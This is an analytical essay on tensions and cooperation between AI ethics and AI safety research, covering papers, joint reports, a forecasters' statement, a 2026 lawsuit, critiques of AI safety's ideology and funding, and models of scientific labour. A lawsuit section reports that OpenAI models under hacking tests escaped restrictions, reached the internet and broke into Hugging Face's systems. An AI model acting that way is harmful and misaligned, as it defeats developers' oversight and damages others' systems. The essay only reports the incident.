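"Bridging" can mean bringing together two communities, two worldviews or two sets of research problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh defend only the last. They doubt that the communities can be united, because they have different priorities and sources of funding. They also doubt that uniting them is always desirable, because separate groups can follow independent lines of research that a forced synthesis might dilute. Because they studied papers, they could not determine whether people would work well together, which would require interviews and fieldwork.

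They accept that confrontation or disengagement may sometimes be a better response to tension than bridging. But they say that researchers in both fields already study some of the same problems separately, and would make more progress by sharing what they learn.

Some of these problems arise only because the two fields' concerns conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for stopping language models from producing toxic speech can also bias those models against marginalized groups. A safety team that measured only toxicity would count the change as an improvement. They also cite a mathematical proof that it is harder to make a learning system both private and robust (able to keep working when someone tampers with its data or inputs) than to achieve either alone. Researchers who work on one property at a time would not encounter this added difficulty.

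They recommend studying such conflicts between safeguards, and four other subjects:

- what tests of an AI system can really establish
- how to balance security against access when developers release models openly
- whether many AI systems that are safe individually are also safe together
- how public oversight could restrain companies that are racing each other.

Ethics and safety researchers already make almost the same complaint about tests, which is that they may not measure what their designers think they measure. An ethics paper may object that a benchmark measures what a model does but misses its effect on people. A safety paper may object that a tool for detecting whether a model believes a statement only detects whether the sentence contains a "not".

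However, choosing a shared problem does not remove the conflict over worldviews. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields meet most directly in value alignment. Papers that bridge the fields typically take a method from safety, such as training a system on a numerical model of what people prefer, and apply it to an ethical question, such as whose values the system should follow. Critics who confront the other field object to this step because they doubt that anyone can combine the values of people who deeply disagree into one target, and they see bridging work as already taking a side in the conflict.

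It is also difficult to connect the two fields' problems without connecting their researchers, since debates, joint tests and shared standards all need people from both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh hope that shared problems will eventually bring the communities closer. It would be worth checking whether people who write one paper spanning both fields go on to write others with the same colleagues.

### Large reports and a shared association

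The best test of whether a joint project combines near-term and long-term research is whether removing either side's part would change the rest. If it wouldn't, the project only pursues two agendas side by side.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, an April 2020 report, comes fairly close to joining near-term and long-term research. Its dozens of authors worked at about 30 organisations, including OpenAI, universities and research institutes. Two of them, Carina Prunkl and Charlotte Stix, had each written about the divide. The authors asked how AI developers could prove that they were keeping their promises, and recommended measures including outside audits, shared records of AI accidents, and bounties for people who find bias or safety flaws in a system. An audit or a bounty can serve both fields, and the authors did not need to agree on which flaws were worse. But their recommendations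 were about institutions and did not require anyone to combine the two fields' research methods.

The *International AI Safety Report* had a wider range of contributors. Around 100 experts worked on the first edition, published in January 2025 and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries and several international bodies. It discussed bias and loss of control in the same chapter, as two ways AI can malfunction. The second edition, published in February 2026, concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable systems and no longer had a separate section on bias. The editors could remove that section without rewriting the discussion of loss of control, which suggests that the first edition had mostly put the two subjects next to each other. This is reasonable for a survey of evidence and gives governments a common source, but it is a limited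 kind of cooperation.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which includes both fields in its name, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention it as a recent attempt to build "hybrid communities", which would mean it connects researchers more than research problems. A shared conference can lead to joint research if its members attend each other's sessions and then write together; otherwise, the two groups only coexist. AIES has offered both groups a meeting place since 2018, so a venue alone is probably not enough.

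### A joint statement by two groups of forecasters

In April 2025 two groups published opposing accounts of the future of AI. *AI 2027* said AI might transform the world within ten years, once it could do AI research by itself. Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet had.

That July, members of both groups attended a two-day workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher at the workshop, then drafted a statement that the others rewrote until they accepted it. In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published the statement as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the newsletter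 of the magazine *Asterisk*.

Five of the statement's eleven points are about the course of AI progress, and the other six are mostly about what to do. Both groups want independent auditors to examine the most advanced systems, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow the industry. They agree that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably follow human values, and that current systems should not have autonomous control of anything critical, such as nuclear weapons. They also agree that it would be dangerous for a company to make very rapid progress in secret.

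Unlike the agreements Stix and Maas had in mind, this one sets out many of the disagreements next to the points of agreement. For instance, both sides support research on alignment and on other ways to control AI. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the other methods to provide much of the control. *AI 2027* accepts this for weaker systems but expects those methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. A reader can therefore tell roughly when the agreement will stop holding. By that standard, Kapoor and colleagues produced a good piece of critical bridging.

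The eleven points address a different divide from the one between near-term and long-term research, though. The two groups mainly disagree about how fast AI will advance and spread, which belongs to the capabilities dimension that Prunkl and Whittlestone described. None of the points is about discrimination or privacy. The part closest to joint research is a plan to develop measurements that would show early on which of the two futures is coming. These measurements would help settle a factual dispute, but not the question of how to weigh an unfair loan decision against a small chance of catastrophe.

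The larger disagreement also remains. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called its biggest difference with Kapoor and Narayanan "paradigmatic", because it expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. In July 2026 the group went well beyond the joint statement. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI laboratories and spreading power among more companies and countries. Both sides already supported openness, but a deliberate delay has little point for someone who thinks that the need for real-world experience will slow AI down anyway. The differences in reasoning that the two groups could leave unresolved when they discussed audits therefore matter a great deal for a delay.

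### The 2026 suit against AI developers

On November 12, 2026, four American non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The plaintiffs were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They say the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, including computer systems. According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), they want the court to make the companies stop developing or releasing anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the suit, and stop AI from independently doing research to create more capable AI.

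Public Citizen had worked on clearly near-term problems. In October and November 2025, it urged the government to stop using the chatbot Grok because of inaccuracy and bias, welcomed a company's decision to bar children from its chatbots, and began tracking state laws on AI in decisions about health coverage. A year later, it was asking a court to prevent the loss of human control over AI.

An incident in July 2026 helps explain the change. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, some of them got around restrictions, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Public Citizen responded in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work* that voluntary industry promises could not replace government action. A decade earlier, most people would have called an AI system escaping its developers' control a long-term problem.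 Baum had predicted that some long-term problems would become near-term ones, and that people who already cared about AI's effects would then take them up. Public Citizen seems to have done so, though probably because of the hacking rather than because anyone had persuaded it to cooperate.

The suit connects present and future harms more closely than the large reports do. The plaintiffs cite the hacking incidents as evidence that the companies cannot control their current systems, and argue that more capable systems could lead to a permanent loss of control. Without the incidents, the warning about the future would depend much more on predictions and the companies' own statements.

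It does much less to join ethics and safety. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in general
- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
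- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control.

All five are typical concerns of AI safety. The list contains nothing about bias or children, yet a group known for opposing bias and protecting children online has joined this case about catastrophe. The four groups can want the injunction for different reasons, so the suit is a fairly clear example of an incompletely theorized agreement. However, the agreement is about legal action and involves no shared research. The day after the filing, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling in the case.

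The plaintiffs also say that the threats from AI have forced them to divert resources from other planned work. If so, long-term concerns can take money from near-term ones, contrary to Krakovna's impression in 2018. But private plaintiffs generally have to show an economic loss to sue under this California law, so these plaintiffs had a legal reason to describe their budgets that way.

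## The case that the conflict is over values, power and resources

Some critics of AI safety think that clearer terms and joint projects would change little, because the two groups already understand each other. These critics think that the groups disagree about whose suffering matters most, that they compete for money and influence, and that AI safety has far more of both.

### Whose harm counts

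In 2023 *Rolling Stone* asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about the harms of language models that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had described. Hinton answered that machines might replace people as the most intelligent beings, and that this was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked that year about dangers such as biometric surveillance, and replied that these would stop mattering once everyone was extinct. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes both men as examples of how AI safety ranks harms. Neither answer looks like a misunderstanding. Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions would describe Hinton's ranking more precisely, but they would not give Gebru a reason to accept it.

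Silva and Oduro argue that the scope of AI safety determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. Their most practical evidence is the frameworks in which leading AI companies set out what would make a model too dangerous without extra safeguards. These frameworks cover help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, and loss of control. Most have no threshold for racial discrimination, however many people it affects. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions, and NVIDIA's framework refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee. A company may deal with discrimination under its other policies, so a missing threshold does not prove neglect, but it does mean that the company's framework contains no promise to stop because of discrimination.

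Even the meaning of "safety" is disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the view that any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. Research on biased hiring software would then qualify. They find that this view conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. The definition could also affect who gets funding. A donor who supports "AI safety" would have to consider an application about hiring bias under the broad definition, but could reject it under a narrow one. People whose grants are at stake therefore have a reason to resist new wording, even if it is clear.

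### Gebru and Torres on the ideas behind AI safety

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the best-known version of this case in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They argue that a "bundle" of seven overlapping ideologies, which they call TESCREAL after the initials, is why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks, as people do.

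The first letter stands for transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves. The last three stand for effective altruism (EA), a community that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and longtermism (L), the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. The other four stand for extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism and rationalism. They include the beliefs that superhuman machines are coming and that our descendants should settle space.

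*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes a paper by Gebru and Torres, who read the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism about who funds whom, and histories of eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. They traced transhumanism back to twentieth-century eugenicists, quoted discriminatory remarks by prominent people in the seven groups, and found many of the same people in several groups. They also named billionaires who together had put tens of billions of dollars into these groups.

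They infer from this that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI, and that companies talk about existential risk to avoid answering for the harm they already do. Torres went further in a podcast interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, saying that without these ideologies we would almost certainly not be talking about AGI today. Torres gives the example of DeepMind, two of whose founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had a long history in the movement before starting the company. Google bought it only later, hoping to make money.

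The paper's evidence about how some companies began is stronger than its evidence about what would have happened otherwise. As Baum pointed out in 2018, human-level intelligence is a long-standing goal of AI research, so people with other beliefs might have pursued it too. An idea's eugenic ancestry also does not establish what people who hold it today believe. Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI do not share the ideologies, or do not know how close they are to them. Their argument is mainly about companies, and applying it to a university researcher who studies reward hacking would require further argument.

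### The reply that the dispute is about facts

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that people who disagree sharply about AI can share assumptions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects AGI to wipe out humanity, wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will have blood on their hands. Both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan agrees that outsiders may need such assumptions pointed out to them, but denies that they form one ideology. An effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI without being a transhumanist. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* calls the TESCREAL label a stereotype that blames everyone who holds any of the beliefs for the worst people who hold one.

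Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts. Anyone who believes AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it, whether or not they care about distant generations. If Brennan is right, evidence about the danger would do more to settle the dispute than arguments about values.

Whether this is true depends on how likely extinction is. About eight billion people are alive today. If AI had a one-in-ten chance of killing them all, the expected loss would be 800 million lives, which is serious even without counting future generations. If the chance were one in a million, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives, and one could reasonably deal with present harms first. But a longtermist who also counts ten trillion future people would put the expected loss at about ten million, and might still give priority to extinction. Values therefore matter most among people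 who think the risk is small.

Agreement on the odds would also leave unanswered the complaint about power, which would hold even if the warnings of danger were right. Torres objects that a small group, almost entirely white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley, has designed a future for everyone else, and that its writings hardly mention what Indigenous communities, Muslims, feminists or disabled people might want.

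### How AI safety became a community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how people concerned about existential risk had built a field. In a 2023 paper, they described safety researchers as a community with shared methods, shared concern about catastrophes and overlapping funders. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they asked how this community keeps itself going, and examined four of its activities:

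- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- research on AI safety
- prize competitions.

They illustrate the process with an imaginary student who wants to do some good with a computer science degree. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models. By then, the community has shaped most of the student's big decisions, and it increasingly shapes what journalists and politicians think about AI.

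Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed the FTX Future Fund, which gave grants to many people and organisations in the field. Ahmed told Hendrix that some grants let computer science professors skip a semester of teaching to do research, and that the professors saw this as ordinary funding and did not ask about the ideas behind it. The fund closed when Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt. Ahmed had wondered whether the community might dissolve within a year, but by 2024 it was bigger than ever.

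Ahmed and colleagues document the AI safety community's forums, prizes and grants, and infer that it will keep its influence because its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. They deliberately did not study AI ethics in the same depth, so they cannot show that AI safety is unusually close-knit. Most academic fields also have prizes, favourite funders and ways of recruiting students.

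The people they describe see the same activities differently. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, says its workshops, competitions and fellowships support researchers and make the field easier to enter. Brennan replies that every social movement raises money and tries to persuade influential people. There is some agreement about the drawbacks, though. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers escaped academia's problems by building their own institutions, but may have lost some of its strengths.

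Ahmed's most serious charge, made to Hendrix, is that people on some forums advised each other not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism, or to play it down. Research paid for by tobacco companies, by contrast, normally names its funder. If such concealment were common, a politician might hear from five apparently independent experts without knowing that one donor supported them all. Ahmed gave no figures, so it is hard to know how common it is.

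### Why some critics refuse to collaborate

If Gebru and Torres are right, collaboration between the two camps could do harm. They argue that nobody can make an "everything system" safe, because engineers cannot design proper tests for a machine with no defined purpose. The safe course, in their view, is to build tools for particular jobs. A tool that only diagnoses one disease, for instance, can be tested on patients with and without it. For someone who holds this view, joining a project to align AGI means accepting that AGI should be built, which is the main point in dispute.

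Another worry is that collaborating with supporters of AGI would suggest that their vision deserves a hearing. Jenna Burrell, who edited the *First Monday* issue with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that these supporters ask their critics for a rival utopia, and that the critics should decline: "We don't want to debate on those terms." Metcalf thought the vision was so far from anything policy could plan for that it was hardly worth refuting.

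Collaboration can also weaken criticism. Gebru and Torres say that by presenting AGI as a safety problem, companies can call themselves safety organisations while they release unsafe products and gain power. An ethics researcher who joined such a company's advisory board might improve one product, but would also help the company look responsible. Even Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour joint work on shared problems, warn that people may cite the other field's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own methods or priorities.

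These reasons count against some kinds of cooperation more than others. An outside audit that can get a product withdrawn protects a company from criticism much less than a seat on a panel. Refusing to cooperate also has a drawback, because officials may then hear mostly from the side that takes part.

A shared policy may be worth little to people who distrust each other, as the case of Torres and Yudkowsky shows. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to the indefinite pause Yudkowsky wants. By Stix and Maas's reasoning, the two could campaign together despite their different reasons. But Torres told Hendrix that even the gloomiest people in AI safety want AGI as soon as it can be made safe, and that Yudkowsky helped get DeepMind funded. The alliance would therefore end as soon as someone announced a safe way to build AGI,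 which is when Torres would think opposition mattered most.

Open hostility is rare in research papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed only 32 of about 3,500 papers as radical confrontation, more of them from ethics than from safety. This count may understate how many researchers feel hostile. Metcalf said that several papers in the *First Monday* issue had struggled to find a publisher, and that earlier reviewers had in effect told their authors not to write about power.

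### The argument that distant risks distract from present harms

Many critics complain that the focus on extinction takes attention and money away from people AI is hurting now. Krakovna replied in 2018 that the two sides might compete for media attention but hardly for talent or money, and called the funding "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". The Future of Life Institute's first grant programme had also funded some work on current economic and legal issues.

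Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the complaint into the form of premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI; it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation; it lets AI companies turn public discussion towards the future; and it leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.
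2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. It therefore distracts from the harm AI does today.

The argument is valid, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both of its premises. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the alarm. Executives did sign a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but so did academics and politicians. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also usually played down the dangers of their products. Companies respond to present harms too, as when Google switched off an image generator in February 2024 that had produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

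The Google example is weak because a company can fix an embarrassing product and still prefer to talk to lawmakers about the distant future. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks that the critics call a distraction. Carina Prunkl, another co-author, argued in an earlier paper that the two sides had more in common than their labels suggested. But the paper acknowledges that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about current harms may want to remove bias and abuse from the data used to train a model, while someone worried about extinction may think this does little good.

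The critics do not need to show all four effects. They could make the simpler argument that a resource is limited, that part of it has gone to existential risk, and that this part would otherwise have gone to present harms. The third claim is the hardest to establish, and whether it is true may depend on whether the resource is public concern, lawmakers' time, grants or jobs.

### Experiments on public concern

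*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. It reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

One group of participants read about existential risks from AI, another about its immediate risks, and a third about its benefits. Each person in these groups read five headlines with short introductions, and the remaining participants read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how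 serious they would be.

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's ratings of immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses.

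| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only result that supports the distraction argument comes from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This difference narrowly missed the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment, but that experiment had no British participants, so it cannot rule out an effect in Britain. Together, the experiments give good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make Americans much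 less worried about present harms.

People in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to win public support for governing AI, similarly report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They think campaigns about extinction have not led to lasting public action. If so, warnings about extinction do not compete well with other concerns for the public's attention.

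*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded from the experiments that the charge of distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the participants read five headlines once, whereas newspaper readers may see such stories for years. Participants could also rate every risk a ten, so the ratings did not force them to choose between risks. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank outcomes, but judged the distraction argument by the ratings. Hoes was more careful than the post, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

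### Lawmakers' time, grants and jobs

Senators cannot give every subject top priority. Hendrix recalls that at one of Chuck Schumer's US Senate forums on AI, Schumer went round the room asking guests to estimate the probability of doom. Ahmed thinks that listening to speculation leaves politicians less time for problems that already have several proposed solutions, which they could try and compare. Metcalf said that groups linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships that place people in Congress, and asked how much room this left for other views. Such fellows could well influence what a busy office works on, but Metcalf did not show what the fellows worked on or who would otherwise have had the jobs.

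Swoboda and colleagues answer that politicians have not neglected present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples show that lawmakers can deal with both subjects, but attention to one may still take time from the other, since the California legislature also had to debate the vetoed bill. Silva and Oduro cite 2025 announcements by the governors of California and New York as signs of a policy shift towards catastrophic risks.

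Whether AI safety grants take money from research on current systems depends on what donors would otherwise have funded. Krakovna doubted that they would have funded research on current systems. Brennan adds that large effective altruist funders, such as Open Philanthropy, divide their money between causes that help people now and causes that help future generations. At such a funder, a bigger AI safety budget might reduce spending on malaria prevention without affecting research on biased software. At governments and universities, however, one budget may have to cover both kinds of AI research. Swoboda and colleagues note that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding as alarm about extinction grew, but this does not show how much they would have received without that alarm.

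Published papers show roughly where researchers have put their effort. Silva and Oduro found that AI safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of papers at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, while AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. Safety therefore did not grow by reducing ethics' share, though it may have attracted new researchers who would otherwise have chosen ethics.

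## The case that separate research communities are useful

Gebru and Torres object to collaboration because they think it could help companies build AGI. Separation may also have advantages even among researchers who trust each other completely. Philosophers of science have studied why a community can learn more if its members do not all pursue the same idea or see the same results.

### Dividing researchers between two methods

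In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical calculations seemed to show that no available force could move a continent. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that their persistence was good for geology, even if it was unreasonable at the time. The title refers to how a community spreads its members over rival theories or methods. If everyone sensibly picks the most promising one, nobody tries the others.

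Suppose six researchers want to solve one problem, and each can use method A or method B. If $n$ people use A, it succeeds with probability $0.6(1 - 0.5^n)$. If $m$ people use B, it succeeds with probability $0.4(1 - 0.5^m)$. Each extra person on a method adds half as much to its chance of success as the one before. If one success is enough and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance of solving the problem is $1 - (1 - P_A)(1 - P_B)$, where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the two methods' chances of success.

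| People on A | People on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 59.1% | 0% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 58.1% | 20.0% | 66.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 56.3% | 30.0% | 69.4% |
| 3 | 3 | 52.5% | 35.0% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 65.6% |
| 0 | 6 | 0% | 39.4% | 39.4% |

Method A is more likely to succeed than method B with any equal number of people. But the sixth person on A raises its chance of success by less than one percentage point, while the first person on B gives B a 20% chance. The best split of the six people is therefore four on A and two on B.

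Kitcher instead assumed, for simplicity, that the two methods cannot both succeed. The chance that one of them succeeds is then the sum of their probabilities, and an even split is best, at 87.5%. Splitting stops being worthwhile if method B is much worse than method A, if there are too few researchers, or if each researcher adds very little.

Researchers' ambition can produce a good split between methods without anyone planning it. Suppose each successful method earns a prize, and everyone who used that method has an equal chance of winning it. If all six researchers work on A, each has just under a 10% chance of winning, so one of them would do better by moving to B and having a 20% chance alone. A second would also gain by moving, but a third would lose. The researchers therefore settle with four on A and two on B, which is also the best split for the community.

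### How shared results can mislead a community

Researchers can also abandon a good method because they all see the same unlucky results. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, imagines four medical researchers who know how well an old treatment works and wonder whether a new one is better. They put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who think the new treatment is probably better test it. The other two work on the old one, which gives them no evidence about the new one.

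In Zollman's example, the new treatment is better, but there is a 16% chance that both trials come out slightly against it. If that happens and all four researchers see both results, even the most optimistic one puts the probability that the new treatment is better at only 0.46. Everyone then gives up on it, so nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only one of the bad results, their estimate would have stayed at about 0.56, and the trials would have continued.

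Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. In others, everyone saw all the results. The rings found the better treatment more often, because an unlucky result misled only a few people while others kept testing. The fully connected groups were much faster when they succeeded. Zollman also tried every possible network of three to six people and found the same general trade-off between speed and reliability.

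In a 2010 follow-up, Zollman found that stubbornness could also prevent researchers from giving up too early. But when researchers were very stubborn and saw few results, many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. A community needs disagreement to last long enough for researchers to test each option properly, and then to end. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn that ways of preserving variety can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

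### How far Zollman's result holds

In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports simulations with larger differences. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

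Larger groups also gained little accuracy when members saw fewer of each other's results, even with Zollman's original success rates. Fully connected groups of 100 found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and needed 20 rounds on average, while rings of 100 found it every time but needed 1,977. If governments had to write rules for AI within a few years, a gain of less than one percentage point would not justify waiting almost a hundred times as long.

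Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when a problem is hard, the group is small and each round produces little data. Some specialised questions about AI may fit that description, but AI ethics and AI safety as a whole produce thousands of papers. Other remedies are also better, such as encouraging some people to keep testing an unpopular option or demanding more data before dropping it. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared several remedies in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* and also found that reducing contact is only one of them.

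Isolation could make a field easier to mislead. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a model in which some members try to win others over to their own view, and better-connected communities are more resistant to this persuasion. A company that paid for favourable research might have a similar effect on AI ethics or AI safety.

Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews some evidence from laboratory experiments in which groups of people searched for the best solution to a puzzle. Limiting what members saw of each other's attempts sometimes improved the group's performance, because people tried more different solutions. But these experiments are far shorter than a research career, and nobody's funding or reputation depends on the answer.

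The best-known historical example has not held up well. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. According to the usual story, his report persuaded researchers to stop investigating bacteria as a cause of ulcers. In the 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified a bacterium that turned out to be the main cause.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched English-language articles on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. The string "acid" appeared about 14.6 times per article and "bacter" only 0.4 times. Most researchers had apparently lost interest in bacteria already, so Palmer's result probably didn't cause them to give up. Radomski and colleagues doubt that other examples of a flawed study leading a whole field to abandon the better theory will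 be easy to find. When many people read a flawed study, more of them can notice the flaw, and scientists usually split into camps rather than all changing their minds. Zollman's mechanism is possible, but there is little historical evidence that it has done much damage.

### Room for unpopular topics

A small subject may also need its own community to survive. Kitcher considers methods that achieve almost nothing until enough people work on them. Suppose 30 researchers all use a method with a 60% chance of success, and an alternative could reach 40% if ten people tried it. Under one of Kitcher's formulas, a single person on the alternative would have a 1.1% chance of success. Each researcher who keeps the current method has a 2% chance of the prize, so nobody switches. If five people switched together, the alternative would have a 20% chance, or 4% for each of them. Kitcher suggests that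 laboratories can solve this problem, because a director who changes method brings a whole team along.

Research communities with their own funders and meetings can support subjects that get little support elsewhere. When many AI researchers dismissed fears about superintelligence, AI safety had donors and web forums that took those fears seriously. On the other side of the divide, the *First Monday* issue that carried Gebru and Torres's paper also published papers on power that had been hard to publish elsewhere.

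In a joint project, the majority's interests can crowd out everyone else's. Suppose a conference has room for ten papers, and 60% of its reviewers always prefer papers on one subject. If reviewers choose each paper by majority vote, that subject could fill all ten places. Bias no longer has its own section in the *International AI Safety Report*, but people who study it could still present their work at FAccT. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also accept that separate lines of inquiry may be worth preserving.

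However, separate communities protect only the topics that their members already care about. A study of how today's police cameras might change politics in 50 years could seem too speculative to the near-term community and too close to present technology to the long-term one. Separation could leave that study without reviewers or funding. A small community also needs its own funding, since a separate conference does little for researchers who cannot afford to do their research.

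### When one slogan covers two problems

Joint campaigns need short messages, which can hide important differences. For example, "independent audits for AI" could mean different kinds of audit. To check hiring software for bias, an auditor needs records of how it treated real applicants from different groups. To find out whether a new model could escape its developers' control, an auditor needs access before release and a secure place to test it. If a law required an audit without specifying which kind, a company could choose the easier one and say it had complied.

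People also often describe future dangers as present problems on a larger scale, which is partly true. Officials may not know which facts a parole program relies on, and engineers may one day not know what goals a far more capable system has. Both problems arise because people cannot easily see how the software reaches its results. But some future problems have no close equivalent today, such as how to supervise a machine that understands its work much better than any supervisor, and people who think only about scaling up present problems could overlook them. Likewise, someone the police wrongly arrest needs a way to appeal and get compensation, and research on controlling superintelligence will not provide either.

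This is a good argument against vague language but a weaker one against working together. A joint report could describe two kinds of audit and who needs each, with the kind of precision Prunkl and Whittlestone ask for.

### Different goals and mistaken readings

The models fit the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety less well than they fit chemistry or medicine. Kitcher notes that scientists may have different goals, but assumes for simplicity that they all want the same result. In the six-person example, it does not matter which method succeeds. But if method A reduced discrimination in lending and method B kept advanced AI under control, success with one would not make up for failure with the other.

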